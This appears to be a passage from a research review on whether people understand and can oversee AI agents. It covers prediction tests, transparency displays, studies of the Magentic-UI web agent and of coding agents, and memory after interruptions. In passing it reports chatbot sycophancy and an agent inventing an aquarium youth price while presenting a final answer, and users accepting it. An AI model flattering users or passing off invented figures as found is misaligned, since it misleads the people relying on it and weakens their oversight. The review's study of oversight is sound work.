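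The instructions must make clear whether the traveller should rank the itineraries as she thinks the agent would or by her own preferences. Only the first ranking tests her understanding, because she could understand the agent perfectly and still disagree with all its rankings. If she ranks by her own preferences, the comparison measures whether the agent's preferences match hers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses this second kind of comparison to find faults in reward functions.

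A language-model agent usually has no such formula for a researcher to read. The researcher can instead repeatedly offer the agent pairs of itineraries and use its choices as the answer key. The agent should be given all relevant facts with each pair, including the conference date, because a ranking based on a wrong date would reflect the agent's beliefs as well as its goals.

Rankings also miss errors of degree. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated with measurements of the model's internal activity for all fifteen traits analysed. They had a fair idea of which instructions would make the chatbot more sycophantic, but they underestimated how sycophantic it would be.

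### When does a correct prediction show understanding?

People can predict a system's behaviour well even when they misunderstand how it works. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, compared the mental models of 1,250 people with the algorithms whose behaviour they were predicting. Participants whose mental model matched the algorithm completely were right 97.5% of the time. But only 133 participants had a complete or high match, and 8% of all participants (about 100 people) predicted at least 80% correctly with a low match or none. So at least two in five of the good predictors had largely the wrong model, and a researcher who saw only the prediction scores could not have told them from those with the right one. The study tested predictions about algorithms rather than agents.

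People can predict a model's answer correctly without understanding the model if they assume it will repeat its earlier answer. Some of Hong and Roth's participants wrote that they had done this. It works well when the question barely changes. Before seeing explanations, participants were right 82% of the time when only a word such as "some" or "all" changed, but 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption behind the old one. The second figure is well below chance, which suggests that participants consistently relied on a wrong assumption.

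Another is to assume that the agent will do what one would do oneself, as some people did when predicting the game-playing agent. The hotel search can separate both habits from real knowledge of what the agent has read. It takes two cases, one in which the agent has not seen the notice about the new venue and one in which it has:

| Case | She expects it to repeat its last search | She expects it to do what she would do | She goes by what it has read |
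|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has not seen the notice | Congress centre (right) | University (wrong) | Congress centre (right) |
| Agent has read the notice | Congress centre (wrong) | University (right) | University (right) |

With only one of the cases, a user could answer correctly by following one of the habits. A user who gets both right has probably kept track of what the agent has read, but a random guesser would also get both right a quarter of the time, so a study needs several such pairs. The answers in the second row assume that the agent acts on the notice. Agents sometimes ignore what they have just read, so the researcher should confirm this with reruns. The plan must also be hidden, because a user could copy the next step from it without knowing the reason.

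A user who understands an agent well can still score poorly if the agent's choices are partly random. If the agent chooses between two equally good hotels and picks the first in six out of ten reruns, even a fully informed user can be right only 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by running them repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with explanations. Randomness therefore accounted for some of the errors, but not most.

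Researchers can also build the test from stable behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Gemma-3-27B misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They counted a change to the prompt as having an effect if it shifted the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it shifted it by at most 15. They also filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Their predictors were AI models, but the same rules would work for people. A study of users should report how many cases it drops, because an agent that often behaves unpredictably is harder to supervise than the remaining cases suggest.

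When the agent's choice is less stable across runs, the researcher can ask for frequencies: "If the agent did this ten times, how often would it choose each hotel?" This distinguishes a user who knows the choice is nearly a toss-up, and answers six and four, from one who is certain the agent will choose the first hotel and may be right on the next run only by chance.

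## Do explanations and status displays improve understanding?

Users can't see the agent's plan in prediction tests, but in ordinary use the agent shows it, along with status lines, reasons and summaries. Designers include these because they expect them to help users understand what the agent is doing, but experiments only partly support this expectation.

The best-known guide to what such a display should contain is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It applies Endsley's three levels to an agent. As Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey summarize it in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, users should learn what the agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. The third level also covers the outcomes that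 the agent predicts and its uncertainty about them. For the conference trip, a display built on the model might look like this:

| Level | Content | What the traveller would read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | Flight on hold; comparing hotels; will book from Monday night |
| 2 | Reasoning | The flight lands on Monday because the conference starts on Tuesday |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | You will arrive the evening before the opening; not sure whether you want to stay the last night |

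Each line accurately reports what the agent is doing, believes or expects, but the outcome it predicts is wrong. The line about uncertainty would draw the traveller's attention away from the mistake. She will catch it only if she checks the Tuesday in the second row against what she knows.

Chen and others tested the model with people directing several unmanned vehicles at once. In an experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016), a software agent recommended plans for each mission and was wrong in three out of eight. Operators made better decisions and reported more trust when the display added the agent's reasoning and predictions, and their workload and response times did not rise. These results cover the operators' decisions and opinions, not how much they knew about the agent, which was not a language model.

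### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues measured understanding in one experiment and performance in another. In both, a human player and a simulated robot worked together on an 89-piece house in the game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and made tools, while the human did the building. The robot used one small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) to infer what the human was doing, and then another to choose its own action.

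In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games. Each person saw about ten minutes of play without any explanation, ten with a status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and ten with the decision trees on screen and the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the recording paused for a SAGAT test with three questions for each level of situation awareness.

| Level | Status phrase compared with no explanation | Decision tree compared with no explanation |
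|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Higher (p < 0.05) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | No significant gain reported | Higher (p < 0.05) |

Perception probably stayed the same because everyone could already see the game from the robot's point of view. Some questions were about which factors the robot considered, and the tree listed those factors, so the gain in comprehension shows that people took in the explanation but not that they could use it. Viewers could also have prepared for the questions, because the interruptions came at regular intervals.

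The second experiment tested whether explanations helped people work with the robot. Paleja and colleagues timed 30 players, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, as they built the house once alone and three times with the robot. They left out SAGAT to avoid interrupting the work. They split the players by how fast they had built alone, which gave 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's inference about them than when it covered only the robot's choice of action.

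Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good enough idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it only slowed them down. This is plausible, but they did not test what the experts knew, and they split the players into two groups only after collecting the data. The players' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. They rated the robot as more intelligent with a decision tree than with no explanation (p < 0.01), although its program was the same and the tree did not make either group faster.

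### Explanation levels in a car and a missile game

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) showed 340 people videos of an automated car doing something unexpected. The car's explanations had three levels. The first reported what the car had detected, such as a running pedestrian. The second added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the third added a 90% risk of hitting him. A control group got no explanation. Participants answered 18 SAGAT-style questions, three for each of six scenes.

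All three levels of explanation raised scores well above those of the control group, but did not differ significantly from one another. Trust was highest at the second level, where people also reported a higher workload than those with first-level explanations or none. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these people were working harder to interpret the scene, and that people who read that a pedestrian intended to cross could foresee the danger without a third-level explanation. The questions were about traffic, so the study measured knowledge of the task more than knowledge of the car.

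In Daronnat and colleagues' online game, 180 people defended cities against missiles, sometimes with help from an aiming program that made the right decision 80% of the time. Six groups of 30 each got a different visual explanation, two for each of three levels. According to the paper's summary, level 1 improved performance and level 2 increased trust, but performance also differed between displays at the same level. One level-1 display numbered the missiles by priority and raised the share of hits that were on threatening missiles by 5 percentage points over play without help. The other level-1 display marked threats with coloured shapes and lowered that share by one point. A level-2 display that drew the missiles' paths did as well as the numbered display.

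The result for trust is also weaker than the summary suggests, because Daronnat and colleagues report only one significant difference between displays, which was between a level-1 and a level-3 display. Participants rated their own situation awareness but were not tested on what they knew, and their ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The level a display belongs to is also debatable. A line showing where a missile is heading could count as an explanation of the program's choice or as a prediction, so two designers could follow the transparency model and build quite different displays for the same level.

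### Understanding and workload

A more complete explanation usually takes more effort to read, but research on AI explanations has not found a consistent effect on workload. In the studies that Sanneman, Tucker and Shah reviewed in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023), extra information sometimes raised workload, sometimes lowered it by giving people what they needed, and sometimes made little difference. They tried to quantify the trade-off between understanding and workload with the information bottleneck, a method that compresses information while keeping what is useful for a given purpose.

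In the ranking test, the travel agent scored the four itineraries at 640 (A), 660 (B), 620 (C) and 600 (D). A display could show the traveller all four scores, or group the itineraries and show only each group's average. *Complexity* is how many bits of information the grouping keeps about which itinerary is which. *Distortion* is the average squared error she would make by using the group's average in place of each itinerary's own score.

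| Display | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One average for all four | 0 bits | 500 |
| Two groups by fare: A and D, B and C | 1 bit | 400 |
| Two groups by score: A and B, C and D | 1 bit | 100 |
| Every score | 2 bits | 0 |

The method looks for the grouping that maximizes

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

where X is the itinerary, Y its score and Z its group. I(Y; Z) is the number of bits that the group gives about the score, and I(X; Z) is the complexity. A larger β favours simpler displays. Both two-group displays give one bit about the score, although one leads to much larger errors than the other. Sanneman and colleagues therefore used distortion as their measure of how informative an explanation was.

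In one of their experiments, each square of a five-by-five grid had a value between −1 and 1. The agent had to cross the grid and collect as much value as possible. Participants saw coloured maps that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the best path and rated their workload. The analysis covered 45 people.

When the values were random, higher distortion went with worse rankings (a correlation of −0.83) and worse paths (−0.68), while higher complexity went with a higher workload (0.53). When the values fell off smoothly from a single peak, distortion was related to understanding in much the same way, but the link between complexity and workload was weaker and not significant (0.23, p = 0.13). In a second experiment, which used colours instead of locations, distortion no longer predicted the quality of people's paths. Based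 on this result, Sanneman and colleagues caution that a good summary also needs a clear visual display.

The link between distortion and understanding follows partly from the study's design, since nobody can rank squares correctly from a map that merges them badly. The comparison between equally complex displays is more useful. A list of itineraries grouped by fare takes as much reading as one grouped by score, but it shows less about what the agent prefers. Similarly, the line "All bookings assume a Tuesday start" would probably help the traveller more than an equally long line about the last hotel the agent opened. The study covered only fixed goals, which participants could examine without a time limit, and did not test whether people could follow what an agent was doing.

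### How much does an aquarium pass save?

The studies so far used robots, cars and games, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a language-model agent that works in a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its plan, each action with a reason, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. The paper reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

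In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer either.

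The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although its residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because she happened to be watching. The question was also ambiguous, because ticket prices changed from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third the weekend price.

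Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. Reading the trace did not always help. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant read that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although there were only two. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

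For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. The full trace stayed available with all three.

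Participants imagined returning to a finished task and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "impossible to confirm" as a right judgement.

| Display | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
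| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The specification therefore looks promising, but each display had its own three tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. People also took longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some found a list of requirements hard to follow without an account of how the search unfolded.

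When participants using the flowchart accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that he could have followed a similar one. But an agent can plan to read the right page and still copy the wrong number from it.

### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

The third study combined the specification with the trace. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot, and each requirement was marked with a tick, a question mark or a cross. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a version of the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the order and asked participants, who could use the web freely, to spend about five minutes on each task.

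They report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples:

g = (new average − old average) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4·df − 1))

Here df is the total number of observations minus two. Participants who caught a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The pooled standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the difference was −0.67 standard deviations. With 26 observations, the correction multiplies that difference by 0.97, giving g = −0.65. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

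Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). The percentages and average ratings in the paper imply the counts in the first two rows below:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

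The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface. People missed as many errors with the new interface, and were more confident when they did (g = 0.85). With the old interface, they had been noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, but this difference disappeared with the new interface.

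The ticks may have contributed to users' confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the display from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user saw a green tick. An automatic version that relied on the agent's account would have the same problem.

With only 12 participants, the estimates of these effects are all imprecise. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors starts at about zero. The time comparison also excludes everyone who missed the error. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. For the same reason, the study shows whether people could judge the agent's output but provides little evidence of what they knew about its beliefs. For example, someone who repeated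 the search could reject the aquarium answer without learning that the agent had made up a price.

### Alerts that leave something out

Displays can also help people act without leaving them better informed afterwards. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four simulated drones, each with six changing readings such as battery level and altitude. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four readings became critical, and participants had to click on them. A briefing beforehand covered either most of these problems or only a few.

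A voice assistant helped users by announcing problems with the drones, but it did not have time to announce them all. For one group, it named each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") in order of appearance until its time ran out. For the other group, it adjusted its announcements to what users had learned in the briefing. If a user already expected trouble with drone 3, it said only "battery low" and used the time saved to announce problems the user did not expect.

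After a short alert, people's first click was right 93% of the time, compared with the 29% expected from someone who went by the words alone. The group with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8% of all problems, and the other group caught 78.5%. Almost all of the benefit came in scenes with a thin briefing, where the groups caught 86.0% and 74.5%. With a full briefing, the difference was not significant.

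Das and colleagues also measured what people believed by asking them, before and after each scene, to mark every reading as critical, possibly critical or not critical. The error score was the squared difference between their answer and the truth, averaged over the readings that did become critical. If "critical" counts as 1, "possibly critical" as 0.5 and "not critical" as 0, for example, then marking a critical reading as "possibly critical" gives a squared error of 0.25. This score ignores false alarms, so someone who marked every reading as "critical" would have an error of zero.

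After the scenes, the two groups' beliefs were about equally accurate. The difference was −0.020, with a 95% interval from −0.089 to 0.048. People may have understood each problem just long enough to click on it. One participant said that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Or they may never have formed a picture of the whole scene. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

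A drone operator may not need to remember a problem she has dealt with, but the traveller needs to remember the date she read in one message when a request for payment arrives later. A study that counted only her quick replies to alerts could fail to show that she had lost track of the trip. The assistant's task was also easier in the experiment because the researchers had written the briefings and knew exactly what each user had been told, whereas an AI travel agent would have to guess whether its user had read the organizers' email. Das and colleagues scored beliefs about the drones, so those scores do not show whether anyone understood the assistant.

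### Why do some displays help?

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what participants had to do. Viewers of the Minecraft robot and the automated car answered questions about information the display had shown them, and they did better than people without the display. Magentic-UI's users had to find mistakes that the display often repeated as facts. A designer who tests a display only with questions about its contents can therefore get good results even when users don't know what is missing from it.

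How much a display should say depends on the reader. The status phrase gave novices in Minecraft useful information, while experts lost time on information they apparently did not need. The drone assistant helped most when people had been told little. On the traveller's first trip, it would make sense for the display to state that the agent asks before paying but not before placing a hold, but by the tenth trip that line would only make the date harder to find.

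A list of steps also leaves the user to work out what the agent assumed. "Opened the conference page" doesn't show whether the agent opened this year's page or last year's, whereas "Assumed that last year's dates still apply" states an assumption the user can disagree with. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked seeing assumptions, and in the third study three of the twelve said they would have changed some of them. These assumptions can depend on small details of a website. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington, but on the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box, it assumed that the user did not.

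Producing the list automatically is harder. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich describe a method for robots whose programmers can say in advance what the software relies on. In their example, a simulated robot arranges blocks on a table while small programs keep checking conditions such as whether it can grip the blocks. A statistical model trained on earlier attempts uses the results to estimate the probability of success. At one point, the robot reported a probability of about 0.05 and said it would be 0.75 if the blocks were grippable. This explanation identifies what is wrong and how much it matters. But Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on users, so it is unknown whether they improve anyone's understanding.

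Nobody can write such a list in advance for an agent that may be asked to do anything on the web. The agent could report its own assumptions, but it would probably leave out those it had not detected, and the traveller's agent never detected that the page was out of date. A separate program could check for common risks, such as a page with last year's date on it or a price that isn't on any page the agent opened. These checks would have caught the wrong starting day and the invented youth price, but the program too would find only the kinds of mistake its developers had thought of.

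These experiments do not isolate the effect of showing assumptions, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the requirements, links and highlighting at the same time. A cleaner test would show two groups the same finished runs, some with planted mistakes. One group would see a list of the agent's steps, and the other a list of its assumptions of equal length. Participants would then answer questions about what the agent believed without seeing the display, before approving or rejecting the work. The test should include mistakes that neither display mentions, to see whether a list of assumptions makes people less likely to look for other problems.

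## How much do users of coding agents understand of the work done for them?

Researchers can test users' understanding more thoroughly in programming than in most other fields. Software can log each action a coding agent takes as it reads and edits files, runs commands and tries to fix what fails. Researchers can also run automated tests to find out whether the finished program works, and write questions about each user's own code.

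But a user can know the code without knowing much about the agent. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a withdrawal deadline to software for golf tournaments. The agent reads in an old document that the server stores times in UTC, the international standard time, but the server has since switched to local time. The agent writes a function that converts every deadline from UTC, and its tests pass because the test computer's clock runs on UTC.

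| Knowledge of | Question | Right answer | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | What does this function do? | Converts the deadline from UTC to local time | The file |
| What the agent did | What did the agent check before writing it? | The old document, but not the server | The log |
| Why it did so | Why does the function convert from UTC? | The agent believed that the server stores times in UTC | The log, and reruns with the document changed |

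The developer could explain every line of the function and still not know that the agent never looked at the server.

### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe in 50 minutes. The students did not know they would be asked questions afterward. Half worked with an agent that edited their files and summarized what it had done, and they could accept or reject its edits. The other half had to write the code themselves, with help from a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

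Each student then answered 12 questions that another model had written about their code. Students couldn't see their files while answering, except for short excerpts included in some questions. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
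| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Overall, the agent's users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot users (p < 0.002). On the snippet question, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This question probably exaggerates the difference in understanding, because people who write their own code may recognize their habits without remembering the lines. The agent's users also had more to remember, because their main program files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users.

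The groups scored almost the same on the question about changes, which comes closest to what a supervisor needs to know. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too easy, or that the agent's users understood how the page behaved but not how the code made it behave that way. The study also had so few students that a real difference of 15 percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

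The students had taken a quiz on web programming beforehand. Among chatbot users, those with higher quiz scores built better pages. With the agent, novices' pages were as accurate as those of more expert students, but the novices understood their code less well. A teacher or employer who looked only at the pages would have missed this difference in understanding.

The agent's users also understood their code better when it was shorter and had a smaller share of comments. This is an exploratory result from 27 people, and students with a clearer idea of the task may have asked for less code. The seven students who at least sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who at least sometimes let edits through automatically averaged 62%. But the first group had also done better on the earlier quiz, so their reviewing habits may not explain the difference.

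For a final test, everyone had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. In a statistical model of the results, the agent's better starting code raised its users' performance by about 18 percentage points, and their poorer comprehension lowered it by about 20. Only the tool was assigned at random, so the model doesn't prove that teaching students about their code would recover those 20 points.

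Students who had used the agent rated their understanding lower, and across both groups these ratings tended to match the scores. But none of the 12 questions was about what the agent had done or assumed. The students stayed with the agent while it worked and sent it about six prompts each, so the experiment did not cover people who leave an agent to work alone.

### Similar losses with chat assistants

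Even a chat assistant that is not an agent can reduce how well users understand their code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people completed one small programming task alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. They then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in each participant's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant, and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

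The unfamiliar code gives a baseline that the game experiment lacked. By this measure, people who had worked with the assistant were about three-fifths of the way from a newcomer's understanding to an author's. Some of their advantage over newcomers may have come from working on the problem rather than from reading the code. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 rated their understanding of both their solutions equally. However, Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person study that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

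Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what developers learned rather than what they knew about their own code. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

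This assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o. It could see the participant's code and write a complete solution on request, but unlike an agent, it did not work through the task on its own, so there was no long series of actions for the participant to reconstruct. The quiz measured knowledge of Trio, which a developer would need to judge an agent's use of it, but did not measure knowledge of any AI system.

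Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In the three where people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%, compared with 24% to 39% in the other three. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, points out that participants chose these patterns themselves, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The review also describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, so it would be premature to conclude that AI assistance always harms learning.

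### Ten developers in an unfamiliar program

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) studied conditions closer to professional work. Ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add features to a golf application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen. They had up to two and a quarter hours to complete six tasks in a fixed order, and 136 automated tests measured their progress.

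The researchers kept three records of each developer:

- **Requests.** Three language models sorted 380 prompts using 37 codes, such as pasting in an error message or giving feedback. They also recorded whether a prompt asked the agent to check its work.
- **Actions.** Researchers divided the screen recordings into 14 activities, such as watching the agent or running tests, and counted single events such as rejecting an edit.
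- **Explanations.** After each task, developers explained how they had worked with Copilot (0 to 3 points) and how their solution worked (0 to 4). The three models marked the second answer against the code the developer had actually submitted, so a textbook account of some better solution would not earn full marks.

Qiao and colleagues matched these records by person, not by time, so they could see that a developer often asked for checks and rarely ran tests, but not whether a particular request or test came before the developer understood something. The understanding score added the scores for both explanations from the first two tasks, for a maximum of 14. The question about process is closer to what the agent did than a question about code would be, but it is about the developer's own approach, which a developer could explain coherently without knowing which files the agent had read.

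For eight of the ten developers, test results and understanding were either both above the group's median or both below it. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests, enough to finish four tasks, but scored zero for understanding, saying "I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31, too few to finish the second task, but scored 10 for understanding. Developers with low understanding asked the agent to verify something in 22% of their prompts, compared with 15% for those with high understanding. The developer who scored zero did so in about 30%.

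Ten people are too few to show that such patterns hold for developers in general. At this sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship would usually go undetected. The grouping is also fragile, since one developer with 67 passed tests counted as a high performer and another with 65 as a low performer. High performers spent 5.5 percentage points more of their time watching the agent, but excluding one developer reduced the difference to 1.1 points. The study does show that a person can get working code from an agent without being able to explain it.

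### What developers do, and what they fear

Developers who oversee agents at work often don't try to follow every step. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025, 12 of them from one company. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

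When reviewing the result, many developers treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." But in the golf example, a plan to "convert deadlines to local time" would look sensible without revealing the false belief behind it. Developers also relied on test results, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". The developers were describing their own habits, and nobody tested what they knew about the agents.

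In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users before building a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the codebase, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. With so few respondents, the 95% interval for the share with the first worry is 37% to 76%, and their worry doesn't show that they actually lost understanding. Nine were concerned about outdated or incorrect context, which gave the golf agent its false belief. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at milestones, so they would be approving work they had not followed continuously.

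### From the code to the agent's beliefs

A good code comprehension score is some evidence that a user knows what the agent believed. A developer who sees that a function converts times from UTC can infer that the agent assumed the stored times were in UTC. Code can reveal more of an agent's assumptions than a travel itinerary does, because a program must specify what to do with each piece of data.

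However, understanding the code is only limited evidence that a user knows the agent's beliefs. The function doesn't show where the agent got its idea, whether it had doubts, or what it had tried and abandoned. The same line would also fit a different belief, for example that the server had switched to local time but older records still needed converting. A low score can also mislead, because a developer who planned the change with the agent might know all the agent's assumptions and still fail to pick out its code from two equivalent snippets. None of these studies measured knowledge of the code and of the agent's beliefs in the same people, so we don't know how closely the two are related. Until a study does, researchers should report comprehension scores only as knowledge of the product.

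Two further questions would cover most of what is missing:

1. "What time zone does the agent think the server uses, and where did it get that from?" (UTC, from the old document.)
2. "If that document had said local time, what would the agent have done differently?" (Left out the conversion, but built the rest of the feature in the same way.)

A developer who has only read the code might answer "UTC" but could not name the source. One who has only skimmed the trace might name the document but not know what depended on it. The researcher can grade answers to the second question by rerunning the agent with the document changed. As with the conference date, the developer should separately say which time zone the server actually uses. A language model could draft such questions from each agent's log, as one did from the students' code.

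### Do users need to understand work that passes its tests?

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that nobody would need to read code that passed its tests, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designers wanted. The golf developer passed 112 tests without being able to explain the solution, which shows that this way of working can produce results. Balepur and colleagues also accept that speed may be enough for a personal project built for fun.

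But complete tests are hard to write, and whoever writes them has to know what could go wrong. The UTC mistake passed because nobody had tested the deadline on a computer set to another time zone. If the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same false belief into the code and the tests. Tests of a program also miss what the agent did along the way, such as the unrelated actions in the operating-system recordings.

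Sometimes understanding the code is part of the job. Another developer in the interviews read and approved every line because colleagues had to make decisions that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked. The case for not reading the code is strongest when someone other than the agent has written the tests, the agent works on an isolated copy, and nobody will have to explain or extend the result. Outside programming, there are usually no tests. Unless someone has built a check for out-of-date pages, the traveller has to catch the wrong date in her itinerary herself.

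## How quickly does understanding return after an interruption?

After an hour away, the traveller returns to a request for payment. She can approve it within seconds, before she has had time to find out that the agent has the wrong date. Researchers therefore have to measure how long returning users take to understand what they are acting on, as well as how long they take to act. Psychologists first studied an easier case, in which a person returns to work that has not changed.

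### Why an unfinished goal fades

Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed that people remember an unfinished goal the same way they remember anything else. Their account, known as memory for goals, departed from ACT-R, a theory of human thinking that runs as a computer program. *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains that a suspended goal in ACT-R stayed active without rehearsal, so a person could resume it immediately and without error. In memory for goals, a goal's activation falls from the moment the person last thought about it, and a less active goal is harder to retrieve.

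The account takes the rate of this decline from ACT-R's equation for ordinary memories. In its usual form, the equation is

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

where B is the activation, each t is the time since one occasion when the person used the memory, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. If the traveller has thought about a goal only once, the sum in brackets is 1/√t. After four minutes it is half of what it was after one minute, and after an hour it is about 13%. Most of the loss therefore comes early. Thinking about the goal again adds a new term to the sum, which is why rehearsal helps.

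Cues in the surroundings can also remind people of a goal. The traveller may not remember that she wanted a seat near the front of the plane until she sees a seating plan. Altmann and Trafton tested their account on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and have to return to goals they set aside several moves earlier. Their simulation reproduced people's behaviour on the puzzle, which let them test predictions about cues and the time it takes to memorise a goal.

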